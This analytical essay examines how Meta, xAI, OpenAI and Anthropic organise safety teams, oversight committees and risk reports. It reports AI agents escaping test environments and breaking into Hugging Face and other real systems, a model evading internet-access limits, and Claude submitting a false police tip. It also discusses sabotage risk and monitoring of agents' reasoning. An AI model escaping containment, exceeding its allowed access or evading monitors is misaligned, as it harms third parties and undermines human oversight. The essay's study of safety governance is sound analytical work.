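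Meta has published some figures on how its AI compares with people, though for content moderation, which means deciding whether posts break its rules. In its latest tests, AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Employees told the Guardian a different story, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, and systems that misjudge nuance, especially in languages other than English. Both may be right, because an average can improve while results for a smaller language get worse. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* welcomes the possible gains but calls for independent oversight of how the systems make decisions. (The board is the body that Meta set up to rule on disputed moderation decisions.)

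Product review is harder than content moderation because a reviewer has to imagine what people will do with something nobody has used yet, while a moderator compares an existing post with an existing rule. Good moderation scores are therefore weak evidence that software can find new kinds of harm. If software takes all the ordinary cases, Meta could also have too few people experienced enough to handle the unusual ones in a few years, since reviewers presumably learn to recognise those by working through hundreds of ordinary cases.

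xAI's best-known failure was of another kind. Grok generated sexualised images of children, a danger that people in the industry had known about for years and that Microsoft's testers had looked for in their own image generator. xAI did not need a large staff to foresee it. A few people could have tested for it before release, provided that Musk was willing to let them delay the product.

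## OpenAI: safety teams formed, merged and reorganised

OpenAI has published far more about its safety teams than xAI, but it reorganises them so often that the descriptions soon go out of date. Since 2023 it has had at least five groups working on safety or preparing for AGI. It has closed three and put a fourth under an executive responsible for both research and safety. OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether the fifth still exists.

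| Team | Purpose | Leaders | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI smarter than people | Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike | Formed July 2023, dissolved May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Miles Brundage | Split up October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Keeping the company's work in line with its mission | Josh Achiam | Formed September 2024, disbanded early 2026 |
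| Preparedness | Testing for catastrophic risks | Aleksander Madry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Dylan Scandinaro | Formed late 2023, status disputed since August 2026 |
| Safety Systems | Making the company's models safe to use | Lilian Weng, Johannes Heidecke, Saachi Jain | Merged into a research and safety group in July 2026 |

### Three teams that closed

OpenAI gave its Superalignment team four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Leike. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Sutskever left in May 2024, and Leike resigned soon afterwards, complaining in public that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team and gave its work to other teams, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics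 just quit* reports.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, the team's share of computing power would have shrunk as the company's total grew. If the total rose tenfold, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 2% of it.

Brundage left in October 2024, partly because he wanted more freedom to publish, and wrote that no leading developer was ready for AGI. OpenAI reassigned the rest of the AGI Readiness team. When it disbanded Mission Alignment, it made Achiam chief futurist. He had reportedly left too by late summer 2026.

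No launch depended on the work of these three teams, which probably made them easier to close. OpenAI can release a model without a theory of how to control superintelligence, but its own framework requires it to test for dangerous capabilities first. The two teams that dealt with released models lasted longer.

### Preparedness before 2026

Madry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, joined OpenAI in 2023 and led Preparedness from its start later that year. His team checked whether the most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or act with dangerous autonomy, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026).

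In July 2024 OpenAI moved Madry to work on AI reasoning without announcing it. Candela became head of the team, and Tejal Patwardhan ran it day to day. By April 2025 Candela had also stepped down, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. He wanted to write code again after years in management, and became an intern on a team working on health care.

A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that the Safety Advisory Group handled all governance. The group's chair at the time was Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years. Its leaders serve one-year terms. Rotating the role brings in new people, but a chair who will soon return to an ordinary team may be reluctant to block a colleague's launch.

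OpenAI later decided to put one person in charge again. It advertised for a Head of Preparedness and hired Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, nearly a year after Candela stepped down.

### The July merger

Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and took over Safety Systems from Weng in 2024. His work included training models to behave as intended, using written rules to decide which answers training should reward, and testing for dangerous capabilities. That testing already overlapped with the purpose of the Preparedness team.

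*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) cites a WIRED report of 10 July 2026 that Heidecke was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was Vice-President of Research and Safety. Jain became interim head of Safety Systems while the company looked for a permanent head.

Mark Chen's reason was that safety should be part of developing a model, according to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Jackson Chen, 2026). By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. The July change was probably smaller than "merger" suggests, because the safety teams had not been fully separate before it.

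It is unclear whether the merger prompted Heidecke to leave or his departure gave the company an opportunity to merge the teams. The next senior employee to leave was Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who left later that summer after less than a year. Her reasons are also unclear. Tom's Guide warns against assuming that the people who left shared a disagreement with the company. Bakalar was reportedly OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, so the company may have had nobody doing that job full time after she left.

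### Whether Preparedness still exists

On 17 August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The move was part of "streamlining" before the company sold shares to the public, according to *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026). The timing attracted attention because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment earlier in July and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

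OpenAI denied the report the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told the technology site TNW. The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety".

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that nobody disputes the arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams are each responsible for a separate risk. No one appears to have lost a job. The disagreement is over whether specialists who share a manager still count as a team. OpenAI had described much the same arrangement to Obsolete in April 2025, before it began looking for a new head.

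The difference could matter for dangers that involve more than one specialty. Suppose a model is good at finding flaws in software and can also work for days without help. The cyber specialist might consider the flaw-finding serious but containable, because an attacker would still have to direct it. The autonomy specialist might not worry much about a model that works for days inside a sealed test environment. But a model with both abilities could break out of that environment and keep working. Somebody has to compare the two assessments. Jain could do it, but she also has to run the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

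The statement, as TNW quoted it, did not mention Scandinaro, so it left unclear what had happened to the post OpenAI had filled in February.

### The October dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI had let the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the incident.

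Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) quotes a company statement saying the three were fired because they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces in full a longer note from 9 October, which added that an internal investigation had found a breach of trust going beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They did not say what information was involved.

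The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that he had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, and that the company told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post. Balesni wrote that someone on his exit call accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. In their letter, the researchers said he had removed sensitive details from material before passing it on, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

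Without the investigation's findings, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The three may have broken a real rule, and the company may also have enforced it more strictly against people whose warnings were unwelcome. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to keep employment matters private, but doing so also prevents outsiders from checking the claim of a more serious breach.

The dispute also points to a practical problem for employees whose job is to talk to outside evaluators. They have to decide many times a day whether a detail is part of the evidence or a trade secret. If the company has no quick way to clear disclosures, a conscientious employee can break the rules by answering a reasonable question. Wang wrote that remaining staff would now fear being next. That seems likely for people in similar jobs, though nobody has measured whether they have become more cautious.

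OpenAI kept working with METR, although the researchers had also feared that it would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations whose staff would assess OpenAI's models from inside the company. OpenAI presented this as part of meeting its commitments under an accord it had signed with the White House.

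In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Apollo's access is narrower than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. Altman had promised to match Anthropic, which was offering outside evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo's six assessors will instead receive selected models, data and records for four months. They may not publish anything based on what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they can report a refusal to confirm. These rules do not settle what an employee may safely tell them.

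### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned at almost the same time and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He worked on safety transparency in Trustworthy AI, a group within Safety Systems, according to Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026). A Mint profile called him the leader of Safety Systems, but Heidecke and then Jain held that post.

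Robinson's job was still influential. Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, and supervised the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*. This work put Robinson in a good position to compare what the company had written about safety with how it worked.

He mainly criticised OpenAI's habit of releasing systems, watching for problems and then fixing them. He argued that trial and error guarantees some errors, and that these become more dangerous as models become more capable. He cited the Hugging Face break-in and a later case in which a model in training got around limits on its internet access. In the later case, the monitoring system should have shut the model down automatically but only alerted staff. OpenAI had disclosed both incidents, so his argument rests more on his interpretation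 of them than on new facts.

Robinson wanted AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers assume that people and equipment will fail and add backups. He also called for new science to ensure that models behave safely when unobserved, before companies build much more capable ones. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. This does not fully answer his concern, because a company can pause after each failure and still be run in a way that leads to more failures.

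### The board's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the month Superalignment ended. Altman was one of the four directors on it, and five employees also had seats, including the heads of Preparedness, Safety Systems and alignment science (OpenAI, 2024). Some members were therefore helping to oversee their own work. By the end of November, three of the five employees had left the company or changed jobs.

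After a 90-day review, the committee recommended that it become independent of management. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair in September 2024. The Decoder lists the other members at that time as Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, all outside directors.

The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. Regulators in two states reviewed the change and obtained conditions in return for not opposing it. The agreement that California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI includes these:

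- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract must give it an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require precautions, including halting a release, even if the model's risk is below the thresholds in OpenAI's own framework.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
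- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and receive the information its directors get.

The Delaware Department of Justice announced parallel conditions in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under these conditions, two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, must stay off the company's board.

OpenAI's committee has unusually strong powers. It can stop a launch that management wants and that the company's written policy allows. At Meta, by contrast, the executive who approves a frontier model also runs the division that built it. Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee's remit covers badly designed chatbots that harm people's mental health as well as weapons of mass destruction (Fortune, 2025).

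Kolter testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He said nobody had pushed back. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), which opposed the restructuring, calls this encouraging but notes that the dates and reasons are not public. The testimony is better evidence of the committee's authority than its written powers, but it comes from the committee's own chair and leaves out how long the delays lasted.

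The committee's capacity is a bigger doubt. All its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. It is also unclear whether, before the Hugging Face break-in, anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes from test environments. Members can't act on a problem they learn about from the news, and the power to halt a release does little when a model causes damage during testing. The committee is also supposed to oversee development, but that would require much more frequent contact with the people running the tests.

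Not For Private Gain also objects that, at the time of its review, every nonprofit director except Kolter sat on the company's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who recently joined both boards, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. A director with such an interest may find it harder to vote for a delay.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board and the Safety and Security Committee on 9 September 2026. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The foundation announced that he would attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. In his government role, he will take no part in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations.

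In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, stressing that these figures were subjective. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can check.

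Christiano's appointment gives Kolter a colleague who can question test results in detail and who has publicly accepted that slowing down may be necessary. It may also meet an outstanding condition of the California agreement, which gave OpenAI a year to have a second director, besides Kolter, serve only on the nonprofit's board. The agreement refers to a "current" director, and Christiano was not on the board in October 2025, so on a strict reading he might not qualify. He still serves the condition's purpose, since he has no vote on the company's board. But he is another part-time member and cannot do the work of a staff.

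### Who was in charge by early December

OpenAI called Jain its interim head of Safety Systems in July and "our head of safety" in August. The leaders for the separate catastrophic risks reported to her, and Glaese oversaw the safety teams as a whole.

Madry, who had left OpenAI in May 2026 to work on making AI useful to businesses, announced in October that he too would return to OpenAI, to work with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Pachocki had asked him to help with questions about the pace of AI progress and how it should affect OpenAI's strategy, according to La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026). That is a different job from running tests, and none of the announcements put him back in charge of Preparedness.

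OpenAI's formal decision process had changed less than its teams. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said that the Safety Advisory Group, with members from across the company, advised OpenAI's leaders and that the board committee oversaw major releases. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gave each body the same role as before. A researcher with a worrying result could therefore still send it to the Safety Advisory Group, even if their team's management had changed.

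However, OpenAI could perhaps bypass the group without breaking the law, although it would be breaking a promise. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI did not update between April 2025 and September 2026, sets out the group's duties. In May 2026 the company also published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with new laws. OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaching this second document, but Not For Private Gain points out that it does not give the group the same responsibility for judging risks and safeguards.

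### Safety inside research, or apart from it

Many decisions that affect safety come long before a launch. Suppose a training exercise rewards a model only for finishing a task, and the model learns to bypass security restrictions to do so. A safety researcher who helps design the exercise can change what it rewards. A reviewer who first sees the finished model three weeks before release can add filters and monitoring or ask for a delay, but the model will still have learned the habit. Christiano's statement lends some support to this reasoning, since he worries that training agents to maximise reward may teach them to undermine human control and hide what they have done.

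Safety staff also benefit from working closely with researchers. Researchers who train models know which results to distrust, and they are more likely to share an awkward result with someone they work beside than with an inspector. Safety staff inside research may also get computing power more easily. The Superalignment team apparently had trouble getting it, despite being promised a share.

The argument for separating safety from research concerns cases where their goals conflict. For example, a training method might make a model cheaper to run but make its reasoning harder for monitors to read, the kind of loss Korbak had been warning about. If safety and research have different heads, the head of safety can object, and a more senior executive has to hear both sides. Under the merged structure, Glaese can settle the matter herself. She might decide wisely, but Mark Chen, Altman and the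 board might never learn that anyone had objected. Junior staff could also hesitate to object, because the executive who influences their promotion is responsible for the research they would be criticising.

In any company, someone eventually has to weigh safety against progress, and if nobody lower down does it, the chief executive must. Separating safety from development affects how senior that person is and how many people know about the disagreement. The drawback is that a head of safety who can object to anything but has no early influence may spend most of the time losing arguments about finished models.

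A company could embed the people who design safer training while keeping the people who judge the result separate. On paper, OpenAI does this, because the Safety Advisory Group reviews the work and the board committee can overrule management. The merger matters more if most of the advisory group's members report to Glaese, because it then affects the reviewers as well as the researchers.

The events of 2026 are weak evidence for or against the merger. Not For Private Gain's account of the Hugging Face break-in dates several of the important mistakes to May, June and early July, before the merger became public, so critics can't fairly blame the merger for them. If Stan is right that safety already reported to a research lead, the merger's supporters can't blame the separation of safety from research either.

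In August, after the merger, OpenAI paused some training and testing of Astra, an unreleased model. In September it gave Astra its highest risk rating for cyber capabilities, which it had not given any model before. Someone in the merged organisation was evidently able to hold work back. But OpenAI acted just after a public break-in, when caution was unusually easy to justify, and it resumed its largest training run on 28 August. A delay over a risk that had not yet been in the news would be a harder test of the organisation's ability to hold work back.

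The dismissals are also less relevant to the merger than they look. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, but the head of a separate safety department could have dismissed him just as easily. A right of appeal to someone outside the line of management, such as the board committee, would protect staff in his position better. The three researchers addressed their letter to that committee, but only after they had lost their jobs. Robinson's criticism raises a different problem for a separate safety team. If the whole company is too confident that it can fix problems later, a team recruited and promoted by the same leaders may well share that confidence.

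The frequent reorganisation is better documented than the harm or benefit of any one structure. Someone who joined Preparedness at the start of 2024 and stayed would have worked under Madry and then Candela, seen other teams take over parts of the work, and then worked under Scandinaro. By August 2026, they would have been in a group under Jain that may or may not still have been a team. After each change, they would have had to relearn which managers would back them when a test went badly.

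## Anthropic: a named officer with written duties

At Anthropic, the same post has been responsible for the company's safety framework since September 2023, whereas OpenAI's safety staff have repeatedly had to work out who was in charge. Anthropic was the first developer to publish such a framework, which it calls the Responsible Scaling Policy. From the start, it promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer to make sure the company followed the policy. The post has kept its name, but the decisions the officer has to make changed considerably in 2026.

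### The officer's six duties

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It requires the officer to be a member of staff and lists six duties:

- proposing changes to the policy when it needs them
- approving decisions to develop or release models, based on the company's risk assessments
- checking that major contracts are consistent with the policy
- overseeing how colleagues carry out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources
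- receiving reports of possible breaches and dealing with them
- deciding what the policy means when its wording is unclear

The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and what the company may develop or release as a result. On a plain reading of the policy, both must agree, so the officer could stop a model by refusing to approve it. But the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them, and in most companies the chief executive would win.

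The power to interpret the policy may matter almost as much, because many precautions apply only once a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic has found one threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, so hard to define that it revised the wording in both April and July 2026. Under the July wording, the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but overall progress stayed constant because other sources of progress had slowed. The officer and the chief executive propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps oversee the company.

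Anthropic's policy requires a named person to make sure that safety work gets enough resources, although it sets no minimum. This duty could prevent the kind of shortage that OpenAI's Superalignment team had.

The officer cannot easily keep bad news from the board. Directors receive quarterly updates on all reports of possible breaches, including those the company has decided are unfounded, and must hear promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a serious safety risk. Staff can raise concerns anonymously and choose who receives them, with at least one option being an executive who does not report to the officer. If the concern is about the officer, one recipient must be a board member, a protection that Meta's framework lacks.

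In March 2026 Anthropic (2026) also published a process for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help people who are unsure and do not want to accuse a colleague. The company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. This promise protects criticism but presumably not the release of trade secrets, so a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissed researchers could still happen at Anthropic.

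### Who has held the post

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, was the first officer while also serving as chief technology officer. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over in October 2024. Version 3.4 does not name the current officer. In a November 2026 post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote that he leads much of Anthropic's safety work.

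When Kaplan took over, Anthropic was also hiring a Head of Responsible Scaling to coordinate the many teams whose work the policy depends on. A chief science officer has little time to check whether each test is on schedule, so it makes sense to delegate that work. However, the policy gives the head no powers, so if a team refuses to cooperate, the head has to rely on the officer's authority.

### What version 3.0 changed

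Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its precautions kept the risk acceptable. The officer therefore had to determine whether a model had reached a threshold and whether the required safeguards were in place. If they were not, the company was supposed to delay training or release.

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The officer and the chief executive now have to judge whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and Anthropic must explain their reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months. Outsiders can often check whether a promised filter exists, but they would find it much harder to show that two executives weighed risks and benefits badly.

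Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. The company also thought that one developer alone could not put some of the strongest precautions in place, and that if it stopped while others carried on, less careful companies would set the pace.

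The old commitment was weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary, Williams and Freund point out that a footnote let Anthropic lower its precautions if a competitor was not taking similar ones. They also accept the company's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, which could mean heavy costs or a pause. Their view of the new version improved as they studied it, but they still think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

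After the change, the officer can record that a risk is high without automatically stopping the company, and so has less reason to play the risk down. But without a rule to point to, the officer will find it harder to refuse a colleague who wants to launch. Anthropic made clear in version 3.1 that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit, but someone has to persuade the company to do so.

The new policy also requires Anthropic to estimate what competitors' unreleased models can do and how well their safeguards work. If Anthropic has a model that could dramatically speed up research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic must match them or delay. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information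 to judge this, which seems right given how little most developers commit to in their published frameworks. The conditions for a compulsory delay may therefore rarely be met.

If the argument that other developers already impose similar risks plays a major role in a decision to go ahead with a release, the board and the Trust must also approve the Risk Report. The officer and the chief executive presumably decide whether the argument played a major role, which weakens this check. Google also allows itself to consider competitors' models, but does not promise a similar vote.

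### One risk report, from draft to outside review

The best-documented example of the process is a pilot from the summer of 2025, before Risk Reports became compulsory. It covered the risk that a model with access to a company's systems might deliberately sabotage the company's work. Anthropic named the drafters as Samuel Bowman, Misha Wagner, Fabien Roger and Holden Karnofsky, who later led the development of version 3.0.

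Drafters depend on many colleagues. The sabotage chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, discusses experience with earlier models, whether training might reward bad behaviour, and tests of the model before release. Researchers who trained the model must explain the training incentives, alignment researchers must supply the test results, and engineers who run the company's internal monitoring must say what it would catch. If any of them is too busy to help, the drafters have to guess or leave a gap.

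Two members of the Alignment Stress-Testing Team, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, then wrote an internal review of the pilot, looking for weaknesses in its argument. The drafters largely agreed with this review and the outside one, but did not share every concern. They thought more time would have settled some of the disagreements, but published anyway because the subject was urgent. Anthropic published both reviews, so readers could see what remained in dispute.

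METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote the outside review. It received an unredacted copy of the report, a draft of the Stress-Testing Team's criticisms, and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed important employees. The draft criticisms were especially useful because an outsider who knows what worried the company's own critics can spend less time finding the weak points. Such reviews also take a good deal of staff time. For a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and the staff best able to answer them were probably also busy with the next model.

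The current policy makes most of this routine. Subject experts draft the report, and colleagues check it for faulty methods and missing evidence. The officer and the chief executive then read the report and the feedback, decide whether to approve the report, and send everything to the board and the Trust. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report. Until July 2026 all regular staff were supposed to receive it, but Anthropic decided that some details had become too sensitive to share with everyone at a growing company.

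Someone also has to decide what to remove from the public version, which probably involves lawyers and security staff. In another report under version 3, Anthropic promised to ask internal and external reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. This is sensible because reviewers who have seen the full text can judge what was removed, while the public cannot.

For the August 2026 report, Anthropic added its own AI, Claude, as a reviewer. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he shares the concern Claude raised that developers who know what an alignment test measures may end up shaping the model to do well on it. An extra reviewer that can read 186 pages in a few minutes is helpful, but it makes little sense to rely on Claude's opinion in a report on whether Claude can be trusted.

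Anthropic must get a formal outside review of a report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and its redactions hide something important to judging the risk. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

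### The teams that supply the evidence

Alignment researchers at Anthropic assess how Claude behaves across many situations and whether it has goals its developers did not intend. The company wants them to use more interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and to attack their own testing methods to find what the tests miss.

In 2024 Anthropic's safeguards staff were building four layers of protection against misuse, such as getting help with weapons. The first limits who can use a model with fewer restrictions. The second filters messages and answers as they appear, and the third uses slower software to examine conversations afterwards. In the fourth, staff respond quickly when someone finds a new jailbreak. Human reviewers handle cases the software cannot settle. The stronger safeguards have been in use since May 2025. The company also wants its internal attackers to become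 better at finding jailbreaks than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting flaws.

Anthropic has lost some experienced safety staff, including Dylan Scandinaro, who left to lead Preparedness at OpenAI. Published safety team headcounts are hard to find, and the prospectus for the company's public share sale gives no figure for safety spending, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The closest measure is the share of Anthropic's AI research computing power used for safety work, which was about 6% during a sample week in July 2026.

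That share is smaller than the fifth that OpenAI once promised Superalignment, but the two are shares of different totals. One week is also a small sample, and some safety work, such as investigating a suspicious account, needs people much more than computers. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its published safety goals, which would let outsiders check whether the officer was getting the resources the policy requires.

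### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust's main power is over the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its trustees can elect and remove the directors who will make up a majority of the board. The filing describes the trustees as having no financial interest in the company and as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

Under the safety policy, the Trust learns about the officer's work through regular briefings and copies of each Risk Report. Since April 2026 the trustees have also been able to demand an outside review and to approve or reject the company's choice of reviewers. They had not demanded a review by the time of the August report, and Mowshowitz thought they should demand one for the next report.

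The trustees learn of the Risk Report for an ordinary release only after the officer and the chief executive have approved it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a particular model. Anthropic's trustees could replace directors who kept allowing dangerous releases, but a dangerous model would probably be in use by the time they did. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety, and that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

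### How well the arrangement has worked

The first problems Anthropic admitted were mostly small. In October 2024, after reviewing its first year under the policy, the company reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It said the delay had improved the tests and posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval to six months. A more worrying problem was that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Tests without these can underestimate a model's capabilities, so a threshold decision based on them may be wrong.

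Later criticism has been about the officer's central task of judging risk. METR (2026) reviewed the AI research section of the February 2026 report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse, and knew from its own research that it is hard to get accurate answers to such surveys.

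METR then examined the August report with much better access, including about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees. In November it concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. METR takes no payment for this work, but AI companies give it free access to their models.

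Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Anthropic may therefore have to get outside review of its next heavily redacted report, although it could argue that none of its current models qualifies.

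McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. If senior staff already held those views in August, the fault was that what they published did not reflect what they knew. He also defended the heavy redactions, saying that explaining exactly what was speeding up the research would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's findings harder to check. His concern about helping competitors is reasonable, but it leaves the company to decide how much of the evidence against its own report the public sees.

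The outside reviews have also been slow. METR commented on the February report about ten weeks after Anthropic published it, and gave its verdict on the August report after about twelve. Neither review was required, so the 30-day target did not apply. But major models appear every few months, so a review that takes twelve weeks is of little use for the decision it examines.

The August report contained damaging admissions. For eleven months, Anthropic had run contractors' conversations with its models, 133 million exchanges, without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz had doubted that Risk Reports would be worthwhile, but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed so much that it could have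 kept quiet. The lapse with the filters was still serious, because the officer is supposed to make sure that colleagues carry out the policy, and an important safeguard was missing for nearly a year.

Anthropic has been slow to notice some of its models' actions outside the company. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests, after a mistake in an outside supplier's test environment gave them access to the internet. The Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, noted in a published letter to the company that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

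In another case that July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the tip had ended up as spam, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. A false tip is far less serious than the catastrophic harms the officer's policy covers, so this case is weak evidence about the officer's judgement. But the same weakness in monitoring could let something worse go unnoticed. Anthropic has set a goal of keeping central records of all important AI development work and using AI to search them for problems, which might have caught these cases sooner.

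### Whether a co-founder can be independent

Both officers Anthropic has named co-founded the company. As chief science officer, Kaplan also helps lead the research whose risks he has to judge. The founders have a large interest in the company's success, and under the securities filing the seven of them will together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Anthropic's rules bar anyone with a financial interest in the company from serving as an outside reviewer of a Risk Report, so neither man would qualify.

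A more independent officer, however, might have less influence. A co-founder can get computing power for a test, and a team leader who ignores a co-founder's request will have to explain why to the chief executive. It is also hard to fire a co-founder for giving unwelcome advice. Dave, the ethics worker whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, had no such protection.

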